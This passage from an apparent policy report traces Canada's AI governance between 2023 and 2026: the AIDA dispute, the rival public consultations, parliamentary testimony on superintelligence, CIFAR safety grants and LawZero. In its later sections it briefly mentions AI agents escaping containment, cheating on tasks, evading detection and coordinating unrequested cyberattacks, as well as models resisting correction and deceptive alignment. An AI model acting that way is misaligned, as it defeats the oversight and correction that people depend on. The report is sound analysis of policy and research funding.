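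Money may have influenced these alliances, though not in the way the funding explanation predicts. The institute that organised support for the bill received money through a programme of the ministry that wrote it, while ICLMG, which helped organise the opposition, took no government money. The professors on both sides mostly worked at public universities. There is no sign that any philanthropic funder of AI safety was involved in the letters. Bengio's laboratory had once received money from Open Philanthropy, but that does not explain why the head of a robotics company signed with him.

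### Speed against scrutiny

Bengio told the House committee in February 2024 that Canada urgently needed flexible AI legislation and that AIDA was moving in the right direction. He wanted amendments but preferred that an imperfect law pass soon, according to Tech Newsday's *Pass Canadian AI law as soon as possible, expert tells Parliament* (2024). Matt Hatfield, who ran OpenMedia, later said the government should regulate AI "right, not first".

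How harmful a delay seems depends on what one expects from AI. Bengio thought human-level systems might be five years away, so a law that took two years to redraft and two more to put into force could arrive too late. The critics were concerned about discrimination and surveillance that were already happening. They had reason to hurry too, but they had to consider what a weak law would do once in force. It might give companies official approval for systems that nobody independent had checked, and Parliament might not return to the subject for years. Canada's privacy law for companies, for example, was already two decades old.

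Supporters of the bill counted on regulations to fill its gaps quickly. Scassa doubted that they would, because regulations are also slow to write and the government expected to need at least two years after the vote. She also saw no particular benefit in being among the first countries with an AI law, which the letter's signatories had presented as an advantage for Canadian business. Michael Geist, another Ottawa law professor, wanted the government to start over.

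Bengio's fears about catastrophe probably made him more impatient, but the two sides were not arguing about extinction. The April 2023 letter, as Hemmadi and IT World Canada quote it, is about fast-moving technology, trustworthy products and the need for clear rules, and its signatories say they want AI systems that uphold human rights. The critics' published objections concern consultation, oversight, exemptions and rights, and people could sign either side's statements without having an opinion about superintelligence.

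Both sides lost, since Canada still had no enforceable AI law in March 2026, nearly three years after Bengio and his co-signatories asked for one within weeks. A supporter could fairly say that they were right to warn about delay. But Champagne's government had chosen to attach AIDA to a large privacy bill and rewrite it midway, and the bill died when the session ended. The letters may not have made much difference.

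### AI Governance and Safety Canada

One Canadian advocacy group, AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS), did tell Parliament about loss of control while the committee was studying AIDA. AIGS calls itself a non-partisan non-profit and focuses mainly on AI that is smarter than people. Its founder, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, began with a June 2022 grant from effective altruism's Long-Term Future Fund to build up a Canadian community working on the safety and governance of advanced AI, as he announced in *New Canada AI safety and governance community*. At the time there were a couple of local meetups and a few dozen interested people.

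*The remarkable story of AIGS Canada* (Tessari L'Allié, 2026), his later account, explains why the group did not continue with that kind of funding. It wanted to influence the federal government, and American grants would have made it look like a vehicle for foreign interference. The usual American funders were also charities, which could not pay for its core political work. The recent collapse of Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange was another obstacle. AIGS raised some money from about 50 members of its own community and incorporated in April 2023, the month his grant ran out.

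AIGS then nearly went bankrupt more than once. Two large donors showed interest in the summer of 2023 but gave nothing, so the group ended its staff contracts and Tessari L'Allié worked unpaid and went into debt. Revenue was about C$40,000 in 2024 and C$80,000 in 2025. On 1 September 2025, AIGS had an empty bank account and a C$4,000 bill, and its founder had reached the limit on all three of his credit cards. An appeal brought in C$20,000 the next day. By mid-2026, AIGS had earned or been pledged C$150,000 for the year, enough for one underpaid employee. More than 700 people had signed up as volunteers.

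These figures come from a fundraising appeal, so Tessari L'Allié had good reason to stress hardship. Still, they count against the view that large amounts of philanthropic money created a safety lobby in Ottawa. American donors paid for AIGS's first year, and it then deliberately sought funding elsewhere. The early grant mattered because it let one person spend a year finding others with the same concern, and someone who believes the funding explanation could argue that this was how a camp began.

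Even if AIGS Canada was part of a safety camp, it was not hostile to AI ethics. It supported the statement about extinction in June 2023, and four months later it announced a board of advisers. By its own account, the board included Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor with a research chair in accountable AI, and Nisarg Shah, who led research on the ethics of AI at the Schwartz Reisman Institute. The group says it supports any work on AI's risks. When it later tried to make AI an election issue, it named its campaign the Coalition for Responsible AI.

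AIGS sought to improve AIDA, and its members spent weeks turning their concerns about losing control of superintelligence into specific recommendations for the bill. Tessari L'Allié then testified alongside Gillian Hadfield of the Schwartz Reisman Institute and Nicole Janssen, one of the executives who had signed the letter supporting AIDA (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology*). Asked whether the bill's wording would go out of date, he said this would not be a problem if the government could change it by regulation. The rights groups instead wanted the important terms fixed in law so that ministers could not quietly alter them.

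That difference reflects different concerns. A statutory list of dangerous systems may leave out the next one if AI's abilities change every few months, but flexibility is a weakness if the main worry is a government too friendly to industry. The committee heard AIGS on a different day from Brandusescu and Bianca Wylie, a technology writer who signed two of the letters, so the record contains no direct exchange between AIGS and either of them. AIGS signed none of the four letters in the table, for or against the bill.

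### The thirty-day consultation and its rival

Mark Carney's government, elected in 2025, dropped the idea of quickly reviving AIDA and turned to a national AI strategy. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, appointed a 28-member task force and invited public comment from 1 to 31 October 2025, in what he called a "national sprint".

The groups that had fought AIDA reacted within weeks. McKelvey's *Public opposition to 30 AI Sprint / People's Consultation on AI* (2025) told colleagues that civil liberties and digital-rights groups active on the earlier bill were leading a protest, and asked colleagues to sign a joint letter. In that letter, the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association's (BCCLA) *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*, the signatories asked Solomon to extend the deadline to February 2026, appoint a more representative task force and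 rewrite the survey, which they thought favoured business. They would not take part until the government agreed.

Forty-one organisations and more than 120 individuals signed at first, and the total later reached 275. Women's shelters, disability groups, Quakers and a union of Québec health workers had joined those who had taken part in the AIDA dispute. Race was a particular complaint. Scassa's *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* reports that a large group of Black scholars wrote to the minister about the task force, and that the government hurriedly added a Black law student to it.

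The joint letter describes ten kinds of harm, including underpaid data work, discriminatory hiring, data centres' heavy water use, sexual deepfakes, and the suicides of teenagers after long conversations with chatbots. It mentions autonomous weapons in the passage on racism but never mentions loss of control or extinction. The signatories accuse "prominent AI evangelists" of promoting an agenda with eugenicist roots, which is close to Gebru and Torres's argument. The American quarrel had clearly reached Canadian activists by then, but they directed this argument at people who promote AI and did not mention safety researchers or their funders.

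AIGS saw Solomon's call for comments as an opportunity, and it happened to have a new policy paper ready. *Preparing for the AI Crisis* warns that companies expect to build AI smarter than people within one to three years, and says Canada is well placed to lead a global response. AIGS used its new donations to hire a part-time coordinator, whose follow-up with members of Parliament led to dozens of meetings.

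On the strategy, as on AIDA, the safety group worked inside a process that the rights groups rejected. Both had sensible reasons. A small organisation that expects a global crisis within three years cannot easily wait for a better consultation, and few officials were yet familiar with its subject. The rights groups had taken part in the AIDA debate in good faith, felt that the government had ignored them, and thought that participating again would only make the result look legitimate.

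The government received over 11,300 submissions and 32 reports from task force members, according to Digital Journal's *Ottawa collected input on AI. Now what?* Officials used four commercial language models to read the submissions and identify common themes. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, reports 64,600 responses to 26 questions. If each answer counts as one response, the average participant answered fewer than six questions.

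The main complaint in BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* is that the official summary contains little data or explanation of its method. For example, the summary reports that respondents wanted Canada to attract and keep talented researchers, but not how many said so. Global News reported that the summary also described "deep skepticism" among the public, so it was not simply favourable to the government.

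The protesters opened their own People's Consultation on AI on 21 January 2026. They published guides for holding local discussions and accepted submissions until late March. ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* (2026) quotes supporters including Mark Hancock, president of CUPE, a large public-sector union, who wanted strong laws to protect workers, the public and the environment, and a real say for workers in how Canada uses AI. Karine Gentelet, who handled relations with civil society at OBVIA, the publicly funded Québec observatory, also supported the consultation. McKelvey said that "AI's real existential threat is to democracy itself". He took the phrase "existential threat" from the extinction debate and may have meant the remark partly as a rebuke.

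The People's Consultation on AI received only 65 submissions, though some summarised group discussions, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Job losses were a common concern. Muslim lawyers wanted mandatory equity and human rights assessments for government systems, and one group proposed taxing companies that profit from AI. Returning to the dispute over AIDA, ICLMG (2026) says that Parliament should define high-impact systems in the law itself rather than leave the definition to regulators or developers.

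Several submissions discussed the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account over violent activity but had not told the police. This failure involved a current product and people died, so it concerns both fields. People who study present harms and people who work on preventing misuse both have reason to ask when a company must report a dangerous user, and rights groups have reason to ask how much companies should watch everyone else.

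Neither consultation is good evidence of what Canadians in general think, because people chose whether to take part. The smaller one is more useful for understanding the critics, whose submissions are public. Organisers sent the submissions to the prime minister and other officials on 30 March. *Submissions from the People's Consultation on AI* (Marita, 2026) is a mailing-list post that forwards their covering email. In the email, the organisers explained that their groups' views had been missing from the official process, partly because of the boycott and partly because the groups lacked the staff to respond in 30 days.

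### Superintelligence comes to Parliament

Meanwhile, parliamentary committees were hearing far more about extinction than they had during the AIDA debate. On 1 December 2025 the House committee on access to information, privacy and ethics heard Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour. According to the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025), both came from Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour had also helped found ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against extinction risk from AI, and Leahy joined its staff the following spring.

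Leahy asked Canada to prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence in the country. He said such a system could overpower individuals, companies and even the national security services. In testimony available on openparliament.ca, he also called for an agreement to restrict and monitor steps towards superintelligence, including AI systems that improve themselves. His proposal depended heavily on other governments, because a ban in Canada alone would do little if American and Chinese companies kept developing the technology.

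Tessari L'Allié appeared before the same committee on 26 January 2026 (House of Commons, *Evidence*, 2026). He says AIGS received six invitations to testify at committee hearings during that period, and that a video of one appearance spread widely on social media. Max Tegmark, who had argued beside Bengio in the Munk Debate, also testified. At that hearing Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois member, wanted to distinguish specialised AI from superintelligence. He said some things, such as parental controls, were easier to regulate than the race to build superintelligence (openparliament.ca). The committee's study covered both, so members could discuss children's use of chatbots and human extinction in the same afternoon.

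In April 2026 a Senate of Canada committee heard the two kinds of expertise on one panel. The transcript lists Leahy, by then ControlAI's director for the United States, and Emily Laidlaw, a University of Calgary professor who held a federally funded chair in cybersecurity law. Sharing a panel is a weak form of contact, because a committee clerk can arrange it without either witness knowing the other, but it let senators ask both the same questions.

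Safety advocates also began to talk more like rights groups. The Wire Report's *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026) describes a Senate witness who wanted a ban to protect democracy as well as to prevent extinction. The previous October, Bengio and Hinton had signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* quotes the statement's concerns, which include lost jobs, disempowerment, and loss of civil liberties and dignity, as well as extinction.

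That statement appeared in the same month as the protest against Solomon's sprint. The sprint letter's signatories would probably have agreed with much of the statement's language about freedom and dignity, but their letter does not mention superintelligence. They may have thought the subject a distraction, or they may not have had room for it, with ten other harms to describe in a few pages.

A broader list of harms can reflect a sincere change of view or an attempt to win allies, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. Bengio, at least, was already voicing worries about concentrated power and threats to democracy before he took extinction risk seriously.

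### AI for All

Carney launched the strategy, called AI for All, on 4 June 2026. It has six pillars, which the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) summarises:

- protecting Canadians and their democracy, through privacy and online safety laws, better national AI safety capabilities and secure government systems
- teaching people to use AI and preparing them for jobs
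- spreading AI among businesses and public services
- building computing infrastructure under Canadian control and keeping researchers in the country
- helping Canadian AI companies grow, partly by buying from them
- working with allied governments on standards and investment

The government's main aim is AI adoption. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that 12% of businesses use AI and sets a target of 60% by 2034. The ministry admits that the public is unconvinced, citing surveys in which 34% of Canadians think AI is good for society, 36% think it is harmful, and half see it as a threat to humanity. It proposes to build trust, since people who think AI is dangerous will not use it.

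The strategy includes both AI ethics and AI safety, but mainly as a means to adoption. Its first pillar covers automated decisions about hiring, lending and health care, as well as deepfakes and disinformation. It also includes a promise to strengthen national AI safety capabilities. A ministry that wants more people to use AI has reason to worry about both biased loan decisions and uncontrollable systems, because either can keep customers away. Campaigners in either field would say that some systems should not be used at all, however much the public trusts them.

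The government addressed some of the critics' complaints by promising modern privacy law and protection for children, and the minister's foreword acknowledges labour, environmental and Indigenous groups. But the government had kept its October deadline and its emphasis on growth. Humanities and social science scholars soon began drafting an open letter asking for a larger role. The petition supporting the letter, *AI for All?*, calls the strategy well-intentioned and argues for including their disciplines, so its organiser objected to who had been consulted, not to money for AI safety.

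AIGS was more optimistic. Tessari L'Allié says the government had already adopted the leading recommendation from each of the group's 2023 and 2024 policy papers, though he does not claim AIGS was the only reason. But he thinks Canada's main decision-makers have shown no real awareness of superintelligence, in words or in actions. The rights groups similarly said that ministers mentioned discrimination and surveillance but kept promoting the technology.

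### Similar complaints, separate campaigns

By 2026 both groups complained that the government was hurrying Canadians into using AI, that companies had too much influence, and that voluntary promises were not enough. Both also defended the right to refuse. Joanna Redden, an academic who supported the People's Consultation, wanted people to be able to refuse AI systems, while Leahy wanted the country to refuse superintelligence.

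The two campaigns asked for different laws, though. A ban on superintelligence would not help a refugee whose claim an existing program had wrongly flagged, and a human rights assessment of immigration software would not stop a laboratory from training a more powerful model. Some measures could address both concerns, as Bengio had argued since 2023. Ronald Deibert, director of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which investigates digital surveillance, asked for one of them, independent audits, when the People's Consultation opened. Neither campaign produced a joint proposal for a law requiring such measures.

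Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's term *compartmentalised coexistence* describes most of this fairly well. People concerned with AI's present harms and people concerned with losing control of it wrote separate letters, used separate tactics and usually testified on different days. The exceptions were AIGS's board of advisers, which came closer to bridging the fields, and the sprint letter's passage about eugenics, which came closest to confrontation. The sharpest disagreement was over whether to pass AIDA quickly, and on that question Bengio's allies were mostly business executives and fellow researchers with no known interest in extinction risk.

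These groups had little money to compete for and were unlikely to win each other's donors, so they lacked one natural reason to quarrel. ICLMG asked its supporters for as little as C$1 a month, and AIGS made one fundraising appeal after another.

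## Public money for AI safety research, 2024–2026

Before the Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, federal money paid for AI safety research in Canada mainly when professors with general funding chose to work on it. The institute gave the subject its own budget. Many of the projects it has funded would have been called responsible AI a few years earlier, so the federal government may have brought AI ethics and AI safety together, or it may only have changed what people call the work.

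### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

*Federal government announces support for AI priorities* (Rutka, 2024) reports that in April 2024 the government announced C$50 million for AI safety, alongside C$2 billion for computing power and C$350 million to help businesses adopt AI. Champagne, still the innovation minister, launched the institute in Montréal on 12 November. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the C$50 million covers five years and the research has two streams. CIFAR funds projects that researchers propose themselves, while the National Research Council, the government's own research organisation, works on federal priorities such as cybersecurity.

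CIFAR's share is C$27 million, as Brooks (2024) reports in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*. The other C$23 million presumably covers the National Research Council's projects and the institute's office. The council had begun 13 projects by late 2025. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, lists only their themes, which include detecting deepfakes, making robots safe, testing models and studying the risks of autonomous agents. These themes are too broad to show whether each project belongs to AI ethics or AI safety.

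The institute is housed in ISED, the ministry that also promotes the AI industry. Rights groups had objected to the same arrangement for AIDA's proposed commissioner. The conflict of interest matters less here because the institute has no regulatory power and because CIFAR, not the minister, runs the researchers' stream. But the institute also wants to test models with the companies that make them, and has signed an agreement to do so with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models.

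The national strategy of June 2026 includes another C$50 million, which ISED says is "to expand the capabilities" of the institute. The matching figure might mean the government announced the same money twice, and Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) describes the strategy as a mixture of new and already-announced measures.

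The strategy's C$50 million for the institute is probably new money. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* describes the earlier C$50 million as funding "to create" the institute over five years, so it should last until about 2029, while the second C$50 million is for expanding it. ISED also labels another C$50 million in the strategy, for the government's job-search website, as Budget 2025 money, but does not label the institute's money that way. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) includes the second C$50 million in more than C$200 million of commitments to the safety institute and the three national AI institutes. If this is all correct, the institute has C$100 million in total. ISED does not say what period the second C$50 million covers, so the increase in the institute's yearly budget is not yet known.

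### Near-term risks first

The co-directors of CIFAR's programme were Catherine Régis, the law professor who had commented on Bengio's rogue AI essay, and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports from their February 2025 webinar that the programme would begin with known and emerging risks, rather than with the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. The near-term risks included deepfakes, misinformation, loss of privacy, bias and discrimination.

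That list could have come from an AI ethics institute, except that it left out a major topic, AI's environmental effects. The programme would not fund research on these effects, such as energy use, because the co-directors wanted to make the most of their budget and keep to safety. Eight months later, the groups protesting against Solomon's consultation listed data centres' water use among their main complaints.

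Bengio was influential in the institute but did not set its priorities alone. The programme first used the wide-ranging international report he was leading to guide what it studied. CIFAR had promised at the launch to address both short-term and long-term risks, so the February statement was about which to address first, and that order soon changed. Davidson (2026) reports in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* that by January 2026 CIFAR's description of the programme ranged from algorithmic bias to the loss of human control over increasingly autonomous systems.

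### Twenty-four projects

The first awards, in June 2025, gave ten projects C$100,000 each for a year. Each could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes all ten. Bengio's team would train an AI system to look for the hidden reasons behind what people and language models say, and to check how accurate those explanations are. He hoped to build a monitor that could stop an AI agent before it did harm. Gillian Hadfield, whose work draws on economics and political science, would have AI agents debate what a community's norms require, and use the debates to measure and improve their reasoning. Another team was building a tool to help civil society groups spot foreign interference in politics.

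In November 2025 CIFAR gave two larger teams C$700,000 each over two years, as Brooks (2025) reports in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*. One is developing free software to help courts and people representing themselves identify fake evidence. Its designers want it to flag uncertain results, since a wrong answer could help send someone to jail. The other team works on Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak. Language models trained on standard English often misclassify it as offensive, so its speakers can have their posts removed or be treated unfairly by automated services. These two awards and the first ten total the C$2.4 million that CIFAR reports for 2025.

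Canada also joined the Alignment Project, a fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute. In July 2025 Canada promised C$1 million, about 3% of the fund's C$29 million total (Government of Canada, 2025). Four Canadian projects joined in February 2026, each receiving C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). These grants total C$660,000, which leaves enough of Canada's contribution to extend two of the four.

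In March 2026 CIFAR gave just over C$1 million to eight social science and humanities projects (Davidson 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). They include a project by economists to design ways to vote on a model's values and a plan for Indigenous communities to oversee AI themselves.

The table below sorts projects by the aims CIFAR describes, because CIFAR does not label them as ethics or safety. A project counts as ethics if it aims to protect people's privacy, fair treatment or independent judgement, or to protect courts, democracy or a community's control of its own affairs. It counts as safety if it aims to keep AI systems under human control, make them do what people intend, or stop them failing through error or attack. A project with aims of both types counts as both, and a passing mention of a risk does not count. CIFAR's description of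 the project on simulated physics data mentions no harm, but the project counts as safety because it received alignment money.

| Round | Project | Researchers | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Detecting foreign interference | Matthew Taylor, Brian McQuinn | Ethics |
| June 2025 | Keeping false information out of the data behind search and chat tools | Ebrahim Bagheri, Jian Tang, Benjamin Fung | Both |
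| June 2025 | Finding hidden explanations for models' answers | Yoshua Bengio | Safety |
| June 2025 | Removing private and explicit material from generative models | Mijung Park | Ethics |
| June 2025 | Alignment through debate about norms | Gillian Hadfield | Safety |
| June 2025 | Finding weaknesses in language models' safeguards | Gauthier Gidel | Safety |
| June 2025 | Making automated chemistry laboratories safe | Alán Aspuru-Guzik | Safety |
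| June 2025 | Testing models used in robots, software and cars | Foutse Khomh, Lei Ma, Randy Goebel | Safety |
| June 2025 | Keeping programmers in control of AI coding tools | Jackie Chi Kit Cheung, Jin Guo | Safety |
| June 2025 | Formal rules for AI agents | Sheila McIlraith | Safety |
| November 2025 | Fake evidence in courts | Ebrahim Bagheri, Maura Grossman and four others | Ethics |
| November 2025 | Bias against Nigerian Pidgin | Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari, Blessing Ogbuokiri and four others | Ethics |
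| February 2026 | Safety guarantees for groups of AI agents | Zhijing Jin | Safety |
| February 2026 | Retraining models that resist correction | Linglong Kong | Safety |
| February 2026 | Simulated physics data for studying how AI learns | Yonatan Kahn | Safety |
| February 2026 | Measuring very rare failures | Bei Jiang | Safety |
| March 2026 | Using AI to correct misinformation | Jean-François Godbout and six others | Ethics |
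| March 2026 | Indigenous governance of AI | Victoria Lemieux and three others | Ethics |
| March 2026 | Democratic methods for aligning models | Clemens Possnig, Elliot Creager, Rohit Lamba | Both |
| March 2026 | Effects of repeated political talks with chatbots | Semra Sevi, Can Mekik | Ethics |
| March 2026 | Teaching models about social norms and institutions | Matt Ratto, Zhijing Jin | Both |
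| March 2026 | Certifying AI for professional roles | Jesse Perla, Kevin Leyton-Brown, Serena Wang | Safety |
| March 2026 | False empathy in health care | Michael Inzlicht | Both |
| March 2026 | Safeguards against AI persuasion in government | Seth Wynes, Sam Johnson | Both |

CIFAR has not broken down the March 2026 total by project, so the next table divides C$1 million equally among the eight.

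| Round | Ethics | Safety | Both | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 2 (C$200,000) | 7 (C$700,000) | 1 (C$100,000) | 10 (C$1,000,000) |
| November 2025 | 2 (C$1,400,000) | 0 | 0 | 2 (C$1,400,000) |
| February 2026 | 0 | 4 (C$660,000) | 0 | 4 (C$660,000) |
| March 2026 (estimated sums) | 3 (C$375,000) | 1 (C$125,000) | 4 (C$500,000) | 8 (C$1,000,000) |
| Total | 7 (C$1,975,000) | 12 (C$1,485,000) | 5 (C$600,000) | 24 (C$4,060,000) |

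Safety has more projects, but ethics has more money because both of the large awards in November went to ethics. The lead in money depends on counting the court project as ethics. That project also covers court documents with invented content, so it could be seen as partly about unreliable AI. Reclassifying it would move C$700,000 out of the ethics column and put safety ahead. Safety would still have more projects after several such changes.

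Much of the work counted as safety is ordinary engineering. No project description mentions extinction, and only six of the twelve safety projects deal directly with alignment or with AI agents that depart from their instructions. Those six (Bengio's, Hadfield's, McIlraith's and three of the four in the Alignment Project) account for C$795,000, about a fifth of the money. The others include work to prevent accidents in an automated laboratory, which would be worth doing even if nobody ever built a superintelligent machine.

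The ethics column is selective too. It covers bias, privacy, misinformation and political persuasion, but no project is about surveillance, the treatment of data workers or the power of technology companies, all major issues for Canadian critics of AI. The project on Indigenous governance comes closest because it concerns who should control AI systems.

### Researchers who work across the fields

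CIFAR names 54 people on the 24 projects. Two of them are each on two projects in different categories. Zhijing Jin, a computer scientist in Toronto, leads the Alignment Project study that uses game theory to look for guarantees that groups of AI agents will not misbehave. A month after that award, she was named on a project with Matt Ratto that combines sociology and computer science. Its premise is that models know too little about social norms and institutions, and so can repeat harmful biases. Ebrahim Bagheri has one project on protecting AI systems from planted falsehoods and another on protecting courts from fake evidence.

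Two people out of 54 is a small number, but most researchers would not expect two awards from one small programme in less than a year. The make-up of the teams is more informative. The project on correcting misinformation includes Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI, an American AI safety non-profit, and Matt Kowal of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. They work with political scientists and psychologists on whether AI can correct factual mistakes in English and French, which does not require the team to agree about superintelligence.

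Hadfield had also connected AI ethics and AI safety before her CIFAR grant. She worked at the Schwartz Reisman Institute and gave evidence on AIDA alongside AIGS. The grant helped her continue this work but did not prompt it.

None of the best-known critics of Canada's AI institutes is on any of the teams. Brandusescu, McKelvey and Roberge, who had opposed AIDA, are absent, as are Colleret and Gingras. They may not have applied, but the programme more readily brought in people who study AI's harms to society than people who study how governments and companies promote AI.

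### Does one public funder join the two fields?

The CIFAR programme is close to a direct test of the prediction that publicly funding both AI ethics and AI safety should narrow the gap between them. It funds research on alignment and on discrimination with federal money, under the same two directors and advisory council. An ethics researcher who wants a grant has no reason to attack safety as a cause, because the fund has "safety" in its name.

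The separate rounds weaken this effect, and the result resembles compartmentalised coexistence. Both November awards went to ethics, and all four in February went to safety. Every June 2025 project included someone from Mila, the Vector Institute or Amii, but only three of the eight March 2026 projects list anyone from those institutes. Most of the social scientists therefore entered through a separate round, much as they had earlier entered CIFAR's separate programme on AI and society.

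The round for the social sciences and humanities also produced four of the five projects that count as both ethics and safety. In that round, CIFAR asked researchers to treat safety as a social problem, and half of the winning teams combined the two fields. Its call for technical proposals produced mostly technical safety projects. The terms of a competition may therefore matter more than who funds it, and a private foundation could have set the same terms.

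In this small sample, the government's funding partners were split between AI safety and AI ethics. The other backers of the Alignment Project include the American organisations Schmidt Sciences (the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy), Amazon Web Services and the non-profit Halcyon Futures. The bias research on Nigerian Pidgin was supported by another Canadian public agency, the International Development Research Centre, which funds research in poorer countries. The government was the only funder known to have paid for both kinds of research.

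It is too early to know whether the funding has changed who works with whom. The first one-year awards ended around the middle of 2026, and papers take time to publish. Outsiders cannot see the rejected proposals, so they cannot tell whether CIFAR turned down many joint projects or received only a few. A good test would be to compare the winners' co-authors before and after their awards with those of similar researchers who won nothing.

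### A wider meaning of "safety"

On a less flattering account, the government took the responsible AI research it already favoured, added some alignment research and called all of it safety, without bringing anyone together. The study of Nigerian Pidgin supports this view. Mila's researchers were studying sexist language as part of responsible AI years earlier, and a project on offensive-language filters that discriminate against a dialect continues that kind of work under a new name. Régis herself called safety research part of Canada's commitment to responsible AI.

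Politicians also had reason to use the word "safety" broadly. Solomon said in November 2025 that safety was about "building trust and developing the tools to uphold it", and that those tools should make AI fairer as well as safer. The institute's work in the international network of AI safety institutes is similarly broad. It and Australia jointly lead the network's work on synthetic content, which covers impersonation and fraud as well as more dramatic kinds of deception.

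Some technical terms also took on broader meanings. In the safety literature, *deceptive alignment* usually means that a model hides its real goals by behaving well during training. Inzlicht's project uses the phrase for a chatbot whose show of empathy makes patients trust it too much. Such a chatbot could do harm without having hidden goals. The borrowed term may help psychologists and safety researchers recognize a shared concern about manipulation, or they may use it for different problems without noticing.

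Régis told The Canadian Press that the programme was "pushing the envelope of what is AI safety", in a report iNFOnews published as *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. She meant that the field was new and there was much to learn, but she also seemed to be acknowledging that the term's meaning was expanding.

Relabelling ethics research as safety cannot explain the whole programme, since at least six projects would count as AI safety by almost anyone's definition. The programme also moved towards alignment after a cautious start. Ottawa joined a British fund for keeping advanced systems under human control, which it did not need to do just to rename ethics research. But relabelling explains the seven ethics projects better than collaboration between the two fields does, because their teams could have done the same work without safety researchers.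 The five mixed projects, which received about 15% of the money, are better evidence that the fields are joining.

The wider meaning of "safety" could still have practical effects. A doctoral student who studies dialect bias may now attend the same meetings as one who studies deceptive agents, apply to the same fund and call herself a safety researcher. According to the funding explanation, donors' preferences shape research communities through such habits. But a shared label can also hide a conflict over priorities, which would become visible if CIFAR had to choose between funding another dialect project and another alignment project.

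### Can C$10 million a year shape a field?

The institute's first C$50 million comes to C$10 million a year. At the same time, the government promised forty times that total, C$2 billion, for computing power. Under the 2026 strategy, the national AI institutes get C$130 million for commercialisation, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, more than two and a half times what the safety institute gets. Régis accepted that the gap between public research on safety and private spending on AI was a problem without an easy solution. Papernot thought that even the C$2 billion was "just keeping us afloat", because academics need so much computing power to study current models.

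Individual awards are also modest. In May 2026 CIFAR (2026) announced C$24 million for 42 new and renewed research chairs, or about C$570,000 each. A C$100,000 safety project is worth less than a fifth of that, and a researcher with a chair will probably not change fields for it. Many researchers who won safety projects already held chairs, so the awards may mostly have added safety work to careers that federal money already supported.

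Research communities cost much less than data centres, so comparing the programme with the cost of building AI makes it look smaller than it is. If CIFAR spends its C$27 million evenly over five years, the annual budget will be C$5.4 million, about seven times the annual value of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant. The published awards account for about 15% of the total, so most of the money could still go to later rounds or to the institutes' own work. Mila, for instance, has used the programme to study how companion chatbots affect vulnerable users.

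The June awards alone could support 20 postdoctoral researchers. Postdocs are freer than their supervisors to take up a new subject, but they also have more need of a job afterwards, and a one-year contract gives them little security. Serena Wang, who is on the project about certifying AI, became one of the new chairs two months after that award, though there is no evidence that the project helped her. If the programme does create a community in which ethics and safety researchers train together, it will have to compete for them with LawZero, a much richer employer in Montréal. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, six times the safety institute's original budget.

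## LawZero's move from philanthropic to government funding, 2025–2026

LawZero relied on private donations for its first year. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million, about six times what its donors were known to have given. The change helps test whether funding divides AI ethics from AI safety, because LawZero's funders changed while its purpose and its founder, Yoshua Bengio, stayed the same. But Bengio had been attracting public money for decades before any donor paid him to work on safety, which complicates the test.

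### A non-profit from inside Mila

LawZero is Bengio's attempt to build the AI without goals that he proposed in 2023. It began inside Mila and became a separate non-profit corporation in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Bengio launched it publicly on 3 June with more than 15 researchers. BetaKit reports that many of its researchers have connections to Mila, which remains LawZero's operating partner.

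Bengio is LawZero's scientific director and shares the presidency with Sam Ramadori, the executive director. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs the board, and Valérie Pisano, the head of Mila, sits on it. According to LawZero's funding announcement, its board and advisory council also include former prime ministers Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand and Stefan Löfven of Sweden, the writer Yuval Noah Harari, and John Rose, a former head of Rolls-Royce (LawZero, 2026). None of these six board and council members is an AI ethics researcher or a technical safety researcher.

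### How Scientist AI would block an action

Technology companies increasingly build AI agents, which act on their own to pursue an objective. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published five days before the award, describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated on cyberattacks that nobody had requested. LawZero's alternative, Scientist AI, is meant to understand and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own.

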